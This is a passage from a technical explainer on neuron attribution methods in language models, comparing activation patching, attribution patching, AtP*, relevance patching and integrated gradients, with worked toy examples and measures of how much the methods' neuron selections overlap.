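The steps above put a corrupted value into a clean run, which researchers call noising. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and checks whether the model moves back towards "Dublin". The two directions can find different neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only A doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only A doesn't break it because B is still intact. Noising therefore finds all three components in the first case and only C in the second, while denoising does the reverse.

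Noising therefore tests whether a neuron is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Nanda considers sufficiency the stronger evidence, because it is more surprising for a single activation to flip the whole output than for a damaged one to make it worse. But this sufficiency is limited, because when a neuron's Irish value restores "Dublin" in the French run, the rest of the model is still processing a question about a capital city. The neuron was enough to change the country, but it might be useless without the other neurons that make the model name a capital.

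Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a well-known form of denoising, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The method doesn't use a second prompt. As *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes it, they corrupt the input with Gaussian noise, then copy activations from the clean run into the noisy one to see which recover the answer. They usually restored whole hidden states, or the outputs of several neighbouring layers together. In this form, causal tracing can point to a layer and a token position, but it doesn't rank the thousands of neurons there. Confusingly, Nanda and others use "causal tracing" for activation patching in general.

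### Direct and total effects

Patching lets the later layers respond to the change, so it measures a neuron's total effect. The direct effect is the part that travels along the residual stream straight to the logits, with every later layer's output held at its original value. If $a_i$ is the neuron's clean activation and $a'_i$ its corrupted one, then, ignoring the final rescaling, the direct effect on the logit difference is

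$$(a'_i-a_i)\,(e_{\text{Dublin}}-e_{\text{Paris}})\cdot v_i$$

This needs no extra runs, since $e$ and $v_i$ are fixed weights. The rest of the total effect is indirect. Yu and Ananiadou's query neurons, which work by activating later neurons, have small direct effects and possibly large total ones. A neuron at the token "Ireland" has no direct effect, because the next-token prediction comes from the last token, "is", and only attention can carry information from "Ireland" to "is". On a prompt about countries in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, Kramár and colleagues found a median ratio of direct to total effect of 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect.

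The total effect of a patch can be smaller than its direct effect when later layers compensate. Suppose the patch directly lowers the logit of "Dublin" by 2, and a later attention head responds by raising it by 1.8. The total effect is then −0.2, so activation patching ranks the neuron low even though it supplied a good part of the answer. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause false negatives that their comparisons can't detect, because they use the total effect as the ground truth.

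### The cost of patching everything

Patching each of Llama-7B's 352,256 neurons at every position in a prompt of about six tokens, such as the one about Ireland, takes about 2.1 million forward passes. The number grows with prompt length and model size. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt, and each needs its own forward pass. Averaging over 100 prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes by 100.

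Attribution patching avoids almost all of these runs by treating the model as a straight line. Let $m_i(z)$ be the metric on the clean prompt when neuron $i$ has activation $z$ and the later layers recompute. The effect that patching measures is $\Delta_i=m_i(a'_i)-m_i(a_i)$. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

$$\Delta_i=(a'_i-a_i)\,m_i'(a_i)+\tfrac12(a'_i-a_i)^2\,m_i''(a_i)+\dots$$

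Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\hat\Delta_i=(a'_i-a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Two forward passes give the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron at every position. Taking the gradient on the clean prompt approximates noising. Nanda's original version takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, which approximates denoising.

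Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes in total. He estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt. The same arithmetic for the model's 307,200 neurons gives a factor of about 7.7 million.

The attribution patching formula is close to older scores. If the corrupted activation is zero, it becomes gradient times activation, apart from the sign. Integrated gradients (IG) would give the exact patching effect if only neuron $i$ moved from $a_i$ to $a'_i$. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient at one end as if it were constant between the two values.

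How much this matters depends on the metric. In the earlier example, the invented neurons A and B each add 3 to a logit of 2 for "Dublin", while "London" has a logit of 4. Setting A to zero lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 25 percentage points, from 98% to 73%. But at 98% the probability barely changes with the logit, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 5 points. Taking the gradient with A at zero and B still on gives 59 points instead. If the metric is the logit difference, both estimates are exact, because in this example A adds directly to the logit.

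In a real model it also passes through later layers, which are not linear. Nanda found that the approximation works fairly well for small changes, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for large ones, such as a whole residual-stream vector. Patching a single neuron makes a very small change, so attribution patching probably works better for neurons than for layers.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

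Nanda intended attribution patching as a first search, followed by exact patching of the neurons with the highest scores. Exact patching catches the false positives, but a neuron that wrongly scores near zero is never tested this way. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such false negatives and proposed a correction for each, which they combined in a method called AtP\*.

One cause is saturation in attention. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, then uses a softmax to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, small changes to its key barely affect it, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change can still reduce it a lot. For example, if the weight is 0.99 and the corrupted key lowers its score by 8, the weight falls by about 0.96, but the gradient predicts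 a fall of only 0.08.

The correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the corrupted query or key, and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the queries and keys together. In Pythia-12B, it accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components. It doesn't improve the ranking of neurons, because it changes only the scores of queries and keys. If a neuron's effect runs through a saturated attention weight in a later layer, its gradient is as misleading as before.

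The other cause does affect neurons. A neuron's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundredth of the true value. The same error would hardly matter if both effects had the same sign.

The correction, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recomputes every neuron's score. With $L$ layers, it combines the absolute values of the $L$ scores:

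$$\hat c_i=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat\Delta_i^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Here $\hat\Delta_i^{(\ell)}$ is the attribution-patching score with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the neuron's own layer always makes its score zero. In the example, suppose the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of 10, and blocking any of the 34 others leaves the score at 0.01. The combined score is about 0.30, which is still well below the true effect of 1 but thirty times higher than before. That may rank the neuron high enough for a researcher to check it. GradDrop needs up to $L$ backward passes instead of one.

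Kramár and colleagues examined the three most serious neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected on one prompt pair in Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so presumably two indirect paths cancelled each other. GradDrop can separate such paths too.

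### Checking the approximations against exact patching

To see how well these methods find neurons, Kramár and colleagues compared them with the exact effects of patching in four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted each neuron at each token position separately and always patched in the noising direction. The neuron tests used three kinds of prompt:

- One pair asks for a country. The clean prompt names Barcelona and the corrupted one Beijing.
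- Another pair consists of two unrelated fragments from a large collection of training text. It tests whether the methods depend on carefully matched prompts.
- A set of 100 pairs asks the model to choose between "a" and "an", with objects such as a boat in the clean prompts and an apple in the corrupted ones.

The simplest competing method, brute force, patches neurons one by one in random order. The others patch many neurons at once and assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Subsampling patches random sets containing 1% or 3% of the neurons. To score a neuron, it compares the average effect of the sets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. "Blocks" divides the neurons into fixed groups, patches each group, and searches the most influential groups first. "Hierarchical" nests small groups inside larger ones so it can narrow the search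 in stages.

The measure of efficiency is the number of forward passes a method needs to find and verify the neurons with the $K$ largest true effects. The method first computes its estimates, then patches neurons one at a time, starting with the highest score. With a perfect ranking, verification would take exactly $K$ passes. Each false positive adds one pass, but if the tenth most important neuron is ranked 50,000th, verifying the top ten takes at least 50,000 passes. Averaging the number of passes over all values of $K$ on a logarithmic scale gives a single number for comparing methods. This average puts more weight on small values of $K$, so that the few most important neurons count as much as the many less important ones.

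Attribution patching clearly beat every method that doesn't use gradients, and AtP\* improved on it further. For neurons, GradDrop helped by correcting a few bad misses on single prompt pairs. The methods needed much less computation when they had to find only 90% of the top neurons, which shows that few false negatives remained. The gradient methods were only somewhat less effective on unmatched text. On the "a" or "an" prompts, cancellation tended to affect different neurons on different pairs, so averaging over pairs already removed much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for neurons on a single pair and plain attribution patching for neurons on a larger set.

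Researchers who can't patch every neuron can still check whether the ranking missed important ones. They set aside the highest-scoring neurons, for example the top 1,024, and patch random subsets of the rest. A statistical test on the results then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any neuron the ranking missed.

This is good evidence that attribution patching can stand in for activation patching at neuron level, at least in one family of models, but not that activation patching picks the right neurons, because the benchmark judged methods by how well they reproduced its results. The benchmark also tested only the order of the neurons, so the approximate scores could still be the wrong size. Noising may have been the easier case, since AtP\* did notably worse when the researchers tried denoising attention components on the task of naming who receives a gift.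 They could not explain why.

### How wrong are the scores themselves?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that most of the error is in the second term of the Taylor expansion, the one with $m_i''$. For neurons measured before the nonlinearity, estimating this term from the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinearity, which is easy to compute, gave corrected scores with errors above 750%, worse than with no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Measuring the activation after the nonlinearity removes the local curvature, because the neuron's contribution to the residual stream, $a_i v_i$, is linear in $a_i$. Any error must then come from later layers or from the metric.

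Zhang and Wang therefore compute the second term through the whole network. They divide its size by the size of the attribution-patching score to get a reliability score. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For neuron A and the probability of "Dublin", the ratio is about 1.4. Adding the second term changes the predicted fall from 5 points to 13, still only about half of the true 25. For such large changes, they split the distance into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error on Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82%.

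The correction takes one forward and two backward passes and is suggested only for components whose reliability score is poor. It may suit attention heads better than neurons. If each neuron needs its own calculation, as the printed procedure implies, patching the neuron outright takes only one forward pass and gives the exact answer.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to correct the fast estimates, and test this on neurons in Gemma-2-9B and two larger Qwen models. They noticed that on a single prompt, many errors have the same sign. So they patch a representative sample of neurons, find the median error, and add it to the estimate of every neuron they haven't patched. They use the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the average error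 was 17% to 26% lower than when all the exact patches were used on the neurons with the largest estimates, for the same running time.

However, smaller errors don't necessarily produce a better ranking. Adding the same number to many scores doesn't change their order relative to each other, unless a researcher ranks by absolute value and some scores are negative. It can change their order relative to the neurons that were patched exactly.

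### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the same difference in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer so that the total is preserved:

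$$\hat\Delta_i^{\text{RelP}}=(a'_i-a_i)\,\rho_i$$

The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the coefficient $\rho_i$ as the gradient of a replacement model, which has the same forward pass as the original but a modified backward pass. In their experiments, Jafari and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient for linear layers and attention and changed it for three other operations.

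The SiLU activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1, which RelP treats as a constant. RelP therefore uses the slope of a straight line from zero to the current point instead of the slope of the curve at that point. At $x=1$ the output is 0.73, so reducing $x$ to 0 lowers it by 0.73. Using the ordinary gradient of 0.93 gives an estimated drop of 0.93, while RelP's slope of 0.73 gives the exact change.

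Most models normalise the residual stream before each block by dividing it by a measure of its size. RelP treats this divisor as a constant.

In gated MLPs, one quantity multiplies another, and RelP halves the gradient through the product. Suppose the two factors are 2 and 3, and patching an earlier neuron brings both to zero. The product falls by 6, but the gradient estimate is 12 because it counts a loss of 6 for each factor. Halving it gives the correct answer. If patching the neuron brought only one factor to zero, the product would still fall by 6, but the halved estimate would be 3.

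These examples show that the rules are most accurate when a change takes an activation all the way to zero. Patching usually moves it to some other value, so whether the rules help in practice has to be tested. Jafari and colleagues did this on 100 prompt pairs in which the model has to name the person who receives a gift. The table shows the correlation they found between each method's scores and the results of activation patching for the outputs of MLP blocks.

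| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |

On the residual stream, RelP also agreed with activation patching better than attribution patching did in all eight models. For attention outputs the gains were mostly small, and attribution patching did slightly better in GPT-2 small (0.979 against 0.962). RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where they ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. One model isn't enough to show that RelP gets worse with size, but most current models are larger than this one.

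Attribution patching did well in the benchmark by Kramár and colleagues, so its very low correlations here probably reflect a difference in units. Jafari and colleagues summed the scores within each MLP output, so they compared whole blocks, and patching a whole block is a much larger change than patching a neuron. A few large values can also dominate this kind of correlation. Nanda had already found that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, which works almost like a second token embedding, is especially hard to approximate with a straight line. One badly estimated block with a large effect could largely explain why the correlation was only 0.195.

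There is reason to expect one of the rules, treating the normalisation divisor as a constant, to make the approximation worse for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues analysed its effect in a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. The rule improved the approximation when the patched vector had a similar length to the original but pointed in a very different direction, as can happen when someone patches an entire residual stream. It mostly made the approximation worse when the two vectors were close together, and patching one neuron changes the residual stream only slightly. Arora and colleagues nevertheless found smaller sets of neurons with RelP than with IG in Llama 3.1 8B, but they tested how well each set preserved the model's behaviour, not whether individual scores matched activation patching.

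## Why do the methods pick different neurons, and how much do their choices overlap?

Attribution methods differ in what value they substitute for a neuron's activation, whether they change one neuron or many at once, and whether they measure the effect or estimate it from a gradient. In a real model, all these differences affect the scores at once, so it is hard to tell why two methods chose different neurons. In functions with only one or two neurons, we can work out every score by hand and examine each difference separately.

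### Four networks to solve by hand

In each network, $f$ is the output, for example the logit of "Dublin" minus the logit of "Paris", and neurons that raise it get positive scores. Removing a neuron means setting it to its baseline value while the other neuron keeps its actual value. A one-neuron IG path measures the effect of this same change. Restoring a neuron means starting with every neuron at its baseline and returning only that one to its actual value. Joint IG moves all the neurons from baseline to actual values together.

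In the OR network, $f=a+b-ab$, both neurons have an activation of 1, and the baseline is 0. The output is 1 if either neuron is on. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is 0 as long as $b$ is on, so gradient times activation gives $a$ a score of 0. Removing $a$ leaves the output at 1, so ablation also gives 0. By symmetry $b$ scores 0 as well, although the two neurons produce the entire output between them. On the joint path both activations equal $\alpha$, and the gradient shrinks from 1 to 0 along the way:

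$$\mathrm{IG}_a=\int_0^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$$

In the AND network, $f=ab$, removing either neuron takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. Joint IG again gives each neuron 1/2, because the gradient with respect to $a$ is now $\alpha$.

The saturated network has one neuron and the output $f=1-e^{-a}$. The activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching the neuron lowers the output by $1-e^{-4}$, or 0.98. A linear estimate multiplies the activation difference of 4 by a gradient. It predicts a drop of 0.07 with the gradient from the clean run, $e^{-4}$, and a drop of 4 with the gradient from the corrupted run, 1. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes its gradient-based score as a first-order approximation of the drop that zeroing the neuron would cause. Here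 that approximation is too low with the clean gradient and too high with the corrupted one. Exact IG gives 0.98, but a 20-step sum gives 0.89 and an 8-step sum 0.76.

For the last network, $f=ac$, the neurons' scores depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose $a$ responds to "Ireland", so its activation is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, which is about France. Suppose $c$ responds to the request for a capital, so its activation is 1 on both. Zeroing $c$ removes the whole output, but patching in its value from the corrupted prompt changes nothing. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that attribution patching gives a neuron a high score only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the prediction is sensitive to that difference. The prediction is sensitive to $c$, but $c$ has the same activation on both prompts.

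| Network and neuron | Clean gradient × distance | Remove one neuron | Restore one neuron | Baseline gradient × distance | Joint IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, either neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND, either neuron | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saturated neuron | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| $f=ac$, neuron $c$, zero baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $f=ac$, neuron $c$, corrupted-prompt baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

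### What each score gets right

Most of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Removal tests whether a neuron is necessary, so the correct score is 0 for the OR network and 1 for the AND network. Restoring tests whether it is sufficient, so the correct scores are 1 for OR and 0 for AND. The choice of baseline in $f=ac$ determines whether the score explains why the model answers "Dublin" at all or why it answers "Dublin" instead of "Paris". Even the clean gradient in the saturated network is accurate for very small changes, which would hardly affect the output, and is wrong only as an estimate of the effect of lowering the activation from 4 to 0.

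Joint IG divides credit for the whole change among the neurons. In both the OR and AND networks, its score of 1/2 is the average of the removal and restoring scores. The IG scores alone therefore don't distinguish the two networks, although removing a neuron is harmless in the OR network and ruins the output in the AND network. This is a small example of a general limit on attribution methods that, like IG, are both complete and linear. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, explained in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), shows that such methods can sometimes do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes.

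Telling every possible combination apart requires testing every subset of neurons, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ neurons. The OR network takes four runs, and twenty neurons take over a million.

Arora and colleagues show that IG and relevance patching (RelP) give the same scores on linear functions, where the gradient is constant. They also prove that RelP's rule of halving the gradient through a product makes the scores add up to the output. In the AND network, this rule gives each neuron 1/2, the same as joint IG. In the OR network, the RelP score depends on how the network computes the function. If it computes $a+b-ab$, RelP gives each neuron 1/2. If it computes the same function as $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, RelP gives 0, because the gradient through the product is already 0 before it is halved. IG gives 1/2 in both cases because it satisfies implementation invariance, which RelP does not.

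Methods called IG can also disagree with each other. Arora and colleagues distinguish conductance, which follows a neuron's activation as the input changes, from IG-inputs, a popular variant that averages the gradient along the input's path and then multiplies it by the neuron's total change in activation. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a neuron's activation is $x^2$, and the output is the square of that activation. Conductance gives the neuron a score of 1, which is the full change in output. IG-inputs gives it 2/3, because it weights the early part of the path as heavily as the rest, even though the gradient is small there and the activation barely changes.

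### How to measure overlap

These differences can change which neurons a method selects. Imagine a model whose output is the sum of the OR, AND and saturated networks plus a plain neuron that always adds 0.3. Every method gives the plain neuron 0.3. Keeping the three highest scores then leads to the following choices:

- Removal picks the AND pair and the saturated neuron.
- The clean gradient picks the AND pair and the plain neuron.
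- Restoring picks the OR pair and the saturated neuron.

The most common measure of overlap between two such sets is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_1,S_2)=\frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}$$

Removal and the clean gradient share two of the four neurons they select between them, for an IoU of 0.5. Removal and restoring share one of five (0.2), and the clean gradient and restoring share none. When two sets of equal size partly overlap, their IoU is lower than the fraction of each set that is shared. If that fraction is $p$, the IoU is $p/(2-p)$, so sharing half gives 0.33.

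Rank correlation compares whole rankings instead of the top few. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks, so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For the six neurons above, removal and the clean gradient have a rank correlation of 0.94, even though a third of the neurons each one selects are different. The two methods disagree only on the order of the saturated neuron and the plain neuron, but the cut-off falls between them. The problem is more serious in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, because nearly all of the ranked neurons are ones that no one would select. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a comparison of attention heads across models, therefore adds rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list.

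An overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of $k$ neurons from a total of $N$ share $k^2/N$ neurons on average. For sets of 100, that is about 13 neurons when drawing from 768, and 0.03 when drawing from all of Llama-7B's neurons. *Rewired or Gated?* uses the hypergeometric distribution, which is the exact distribution of random overlaps, to calculate how likely chance is to produce an overlap at least as large as the observed one.

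Ties can also affect overlap. In the six-neuron example, joint IG ranks the saturated neuron first, followed by the four OR and AND neurons, which all score 0.5. Its IoU with removal ranges from 0.2 to 1, depending on which two of those four the software keeps. Software usually breaks ties in a fixed way, such as by position in the model, which can create agreement unrelated to importance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that the overlap between two models' attention heads fell sharply when ties between heads were broken at random. Repeated extractions of bundles of connections, another kind of unit, from a single model had an IoU of only 0.78 to 0.80. An IoU of 0.8 between two methods could therefore be about as high as the measurement allows.

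### Six methods that look for concepts

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six methods for ranking neurons in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Each method ranks neurons for a concept, such as a part of speech. The neurons are the 768 entries of a layer's hidden state, not entries inside the MLP block.

Two of the methods use only statistics about activations. Probeless takes the difference between a neuron's average activation on words that belong to the concept and its average on words that don't. The other measures how much the words on which a neuron is especially active overlap with the words that belong to the concept. The remaining four train a classifier to recognise the concept from the activations. Lasso, Ridge and ElasticNet all rank neurons by their weights in a linear classifier, but Lasso forces most of the weights to zero,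 Ridge spreads weight over neurons that carry similar information, and ElasticNet is a compromise between the two. The Gaussian method assumes that activations follow a bell curve and selects neurons one at a time, adding the most informative one at each step.

Fan and colleagues summarise the agreement with two scores. AvgOverlap is a method's average IoU with the $M-1$ others:

$$\mathrm{AvgOverlap}_i=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{IoU}(S_i,S_j)$$

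NeuronVote takes the order into account. If each method selects $s$ neurons, a neuron in position $r$ of a method's ranking gets a vote of $s-r$. A method's NeuronVote is the IoU between its selection and the neurons with the most votes from the other methods. The table shows both scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over layers 1, 6 and 12 and over selections of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
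|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| ElasticNet | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Activation mask | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, over 60% of top neurons shared, which describes the pairs of methods that agreed most. Probeless and ElasticNet overlapped by up to 66%, and ElasticNet and Lasso by up to 64%, while Ridge never overlapped with any other method by more than 29%. These percentages may also not be on the IoU scale, since the paper's formula for pairs takes the intersection without dividing by the union. If 66% is the share of neurons in common, it corresponds to an IoU of 0.49. For a typical pair, 0.27 is the better guide, and even that is the average for the method that agreed most with the rest. All six methods clearly beat chance, though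 the Gaussian method only by a small margin.

Agreement also changed with depth. In BERT, ElasticNet's NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in the last layer, while Probeless's score hardly changed. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in the last layers are highly correlated, which leaves a classifier many equally good ways to distribute its weights.

Fan and colleagues included neither IG nor activation patching among the six methods. They left out methods that find neurons for an output, citing Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron procedure as an example. Their numbers therefore don't show how much knowledge-neuron scores and activation patching overlap.

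### Methods that explain a prediction

Several more recent studies compare rankings for a prediction, although most use a single task or a unit other than the MLP neuron. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* ranks MLP neurons in pythia-1b, which has 131,072 of them, on the choice between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The main method was RelP with a zero baseline and the gradient through later MLP blocks switched off. The table shows how changing one choice at a time affected the ranking.

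| Change to the method | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the paired prompt instead of zero | 50, in the same order | 944 |
| IG with 8 steps instead of RelP | 44 | – |
| Effects through later MLP blocks included | 42 | 356 |

Random selection would produce almost no shared neurons in the top 50 and about 8 in the top 1,024, so all of these overlaps are large by comparison. The overlaps in the last row correspond to IoU values of 0.72 for the top 50 and 0.21 for the top 1,024. The methods agree on a small group of very influential neurons but much less on the lower-ranked neurons, where scores are small and many neurons differ mainly in how much of their effect is indirect.

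Changing the baseline made surprisingly little difference, even though neuron $c$'s score in $f=ac$ depends entirely on the baseline. The design of the test probably explains this. RelP treated attention weights and other multipliers as constants, so a neuron that works by multiplying another one got no credit for that effect under either baseline. Averaging over a balanced set of prompts also largely cancels out the score of a neuron that always pushes towards "is", because it helps with singular subjects and hurts with plural ones.

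In *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Chun and Hur compared IG with causal tracing by layer, not by neuron, in GPT2-XL. Averaged over 500 factual prompts, IG scores pointed to layers 1 to 5 and causal tracing scores to layers 13 to 17, so the selections did not overlap. They then used the editing methods ROME and MEMIT to change facts in the chosen layers, and measured reliability (how often the edit works) and locality (how well unrelated facts survive it).

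| Editing method | Layers chosen by | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | IG (layer 1) | 65.6 | 56.9 |
| ROME | Causal tracing (layer 17) | 99.9 | 67.8 |
| MEMIT | IG (layers 1–5) | 48.3 | 88.0 |
| MEMIT | Causal tracing (layers 13–17) | 64.4 | 81.9 |

Chun and Hur conclude that causal tracing finds better layers for making an edit and that IG is better at preserving unrelated knowledge, but the second conclusion holds only for MEMIT. The first may partly reflect the choice of editors, since Meng and colleagues developed ROME alongside causal tracing. Causal tracing also restored ten neighbouring MLP blocks at a time in a noisy run, whereas IG scored individual neurons, starting from a baseline of zero. Any of these differences might explain a gap between early and middle layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the two methods would choose different neurons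 within a layer.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares an IG ranking with a causal ranking of the individual dimensions inside an attention head. The two rankings agreed on the top dimension in Qwen3.5-4B but not in most of the other models. In three of the models where they disagreed, a classifier using one dimension did as well, or nearly as well, as one using the whole head. One would expect this if several dimensions carried much the same signal, as the neurons in the OR network do, because the methods could then pick different copies of it.

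Even attribution patching, which is meant to reproduce activation patching, doesn't always agree with it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two on models that control robots from images and instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation was 0.97. In another model, π0.5, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for changes of direction in the instruction, but activation patching found a negative effect. These effects are for parts of the model larger than neurons. *Matryoshka attribution* compared rankings of attention heads and MLP blocks and found that they disagreed mainly on the MLP blocks.

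### Why agreement doesn't show that a method is right

Two methods can agree because they miss the same effect, or disagree because they measure different ones. In the OR network, removal and the clean gradient both give each neuron a score of 0. Someone who took this agreement as confirmation would discard the only two neurons that produce the output. Removal and restoring give opposite scores, and both are correct, because removal tests whether a neuron is necessary for the output and restoring tests whether it is sufficient.

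*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark is circular if it uses one attribution method to decide where a model stores a fact and then tests other methods against that answer. It measures agreement with the chosen method, and the methods could both be wrong. Comparing attribution patching with activation patching is still useful, because attribution patching is only meant to approximate activation patching.

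Fan and colleagues defend a weaker idea, that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. This is reasonable if the methods' errors are independent. But three of the six methods train almost the same linear classifier, and IG, RelP and attribution patching all depend on gradients. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could act as a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that picks different neurons. A new method that was the first to find the right neurons would also score badly. They hope to reduce the problem by including many different methods, and consider it mostly theoretical.

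In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement predicts causal importance. They ranked rows of weight matrices instead of neurons, set the lowest-scoring 30% to zero, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If a ranking is good, removing its least important rows should do little harm. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, and the rank correlation between rankings made from 8 and from 128 sample texts. LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, the source of RelP's rules. The consensus averages the ranks from LRP and IG.

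| Ranking | Correlation between 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights × activations (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two rankings that changed least across different sets of texts were by far the worst at identifying rows the model didn't need. They are stable because a row's typical size varies little from one set of texts to another, but size is a poor guide to importance.

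Voting has some support, since the consensus ranking did the least damage on four of the five models and about as little as IG on the fifth. When Eswar and colleagues removed only the rows that both LRP and IG ranked in the lowest 30%, perplexity was just 10.7. However, this set is smaller than either method's own set, which by itself limits the damage. They also found that rows where the two methods disagreed carried a stronger causal signal than the consensus, so discarding every disputed row would lose useful information.

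A model may have many sets of neurons that work, and two good methods can find different ones, so a low overlap doesn't show that either method is wrong. At the 30% level, LRP, IG and their consensus had an average IoU of 0.63 to 0.68, though the consensus inflates this because it contains the other two. In a second experiment, on one behaviour, the top 1% of rows chosen by LRP and IG had an IoU of only 0.03 to 0.06, yet changing either set produced the behaviour. Similarly, the pythia-1b rankings had only 356 of 1,024 neurons in common, but both sets, together with the relevant attention heads, scored at least 94.9% on tests of necessity and sufficiency.

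### Why a trained classifier is a biased judge

Agreement can't settle which ranking is better, and classifier accuracy is a weak test too, because a classifier can do well with poor neurons. Researchers who study concepts often train a classifier to recognise, say, past tense from only the top-ranked neurons, and treat higher accuracy as evidence of a better ranking. When Fan and colleagues trained one on BERT to recognise parts of speech, its average accuracy was 92% with 100 randomly chosen neurons, 96% with the top 100 from Probeless and 98% with the top 100 from Ridge. Even a good ranking can therefore improve only slightly on a random choice.

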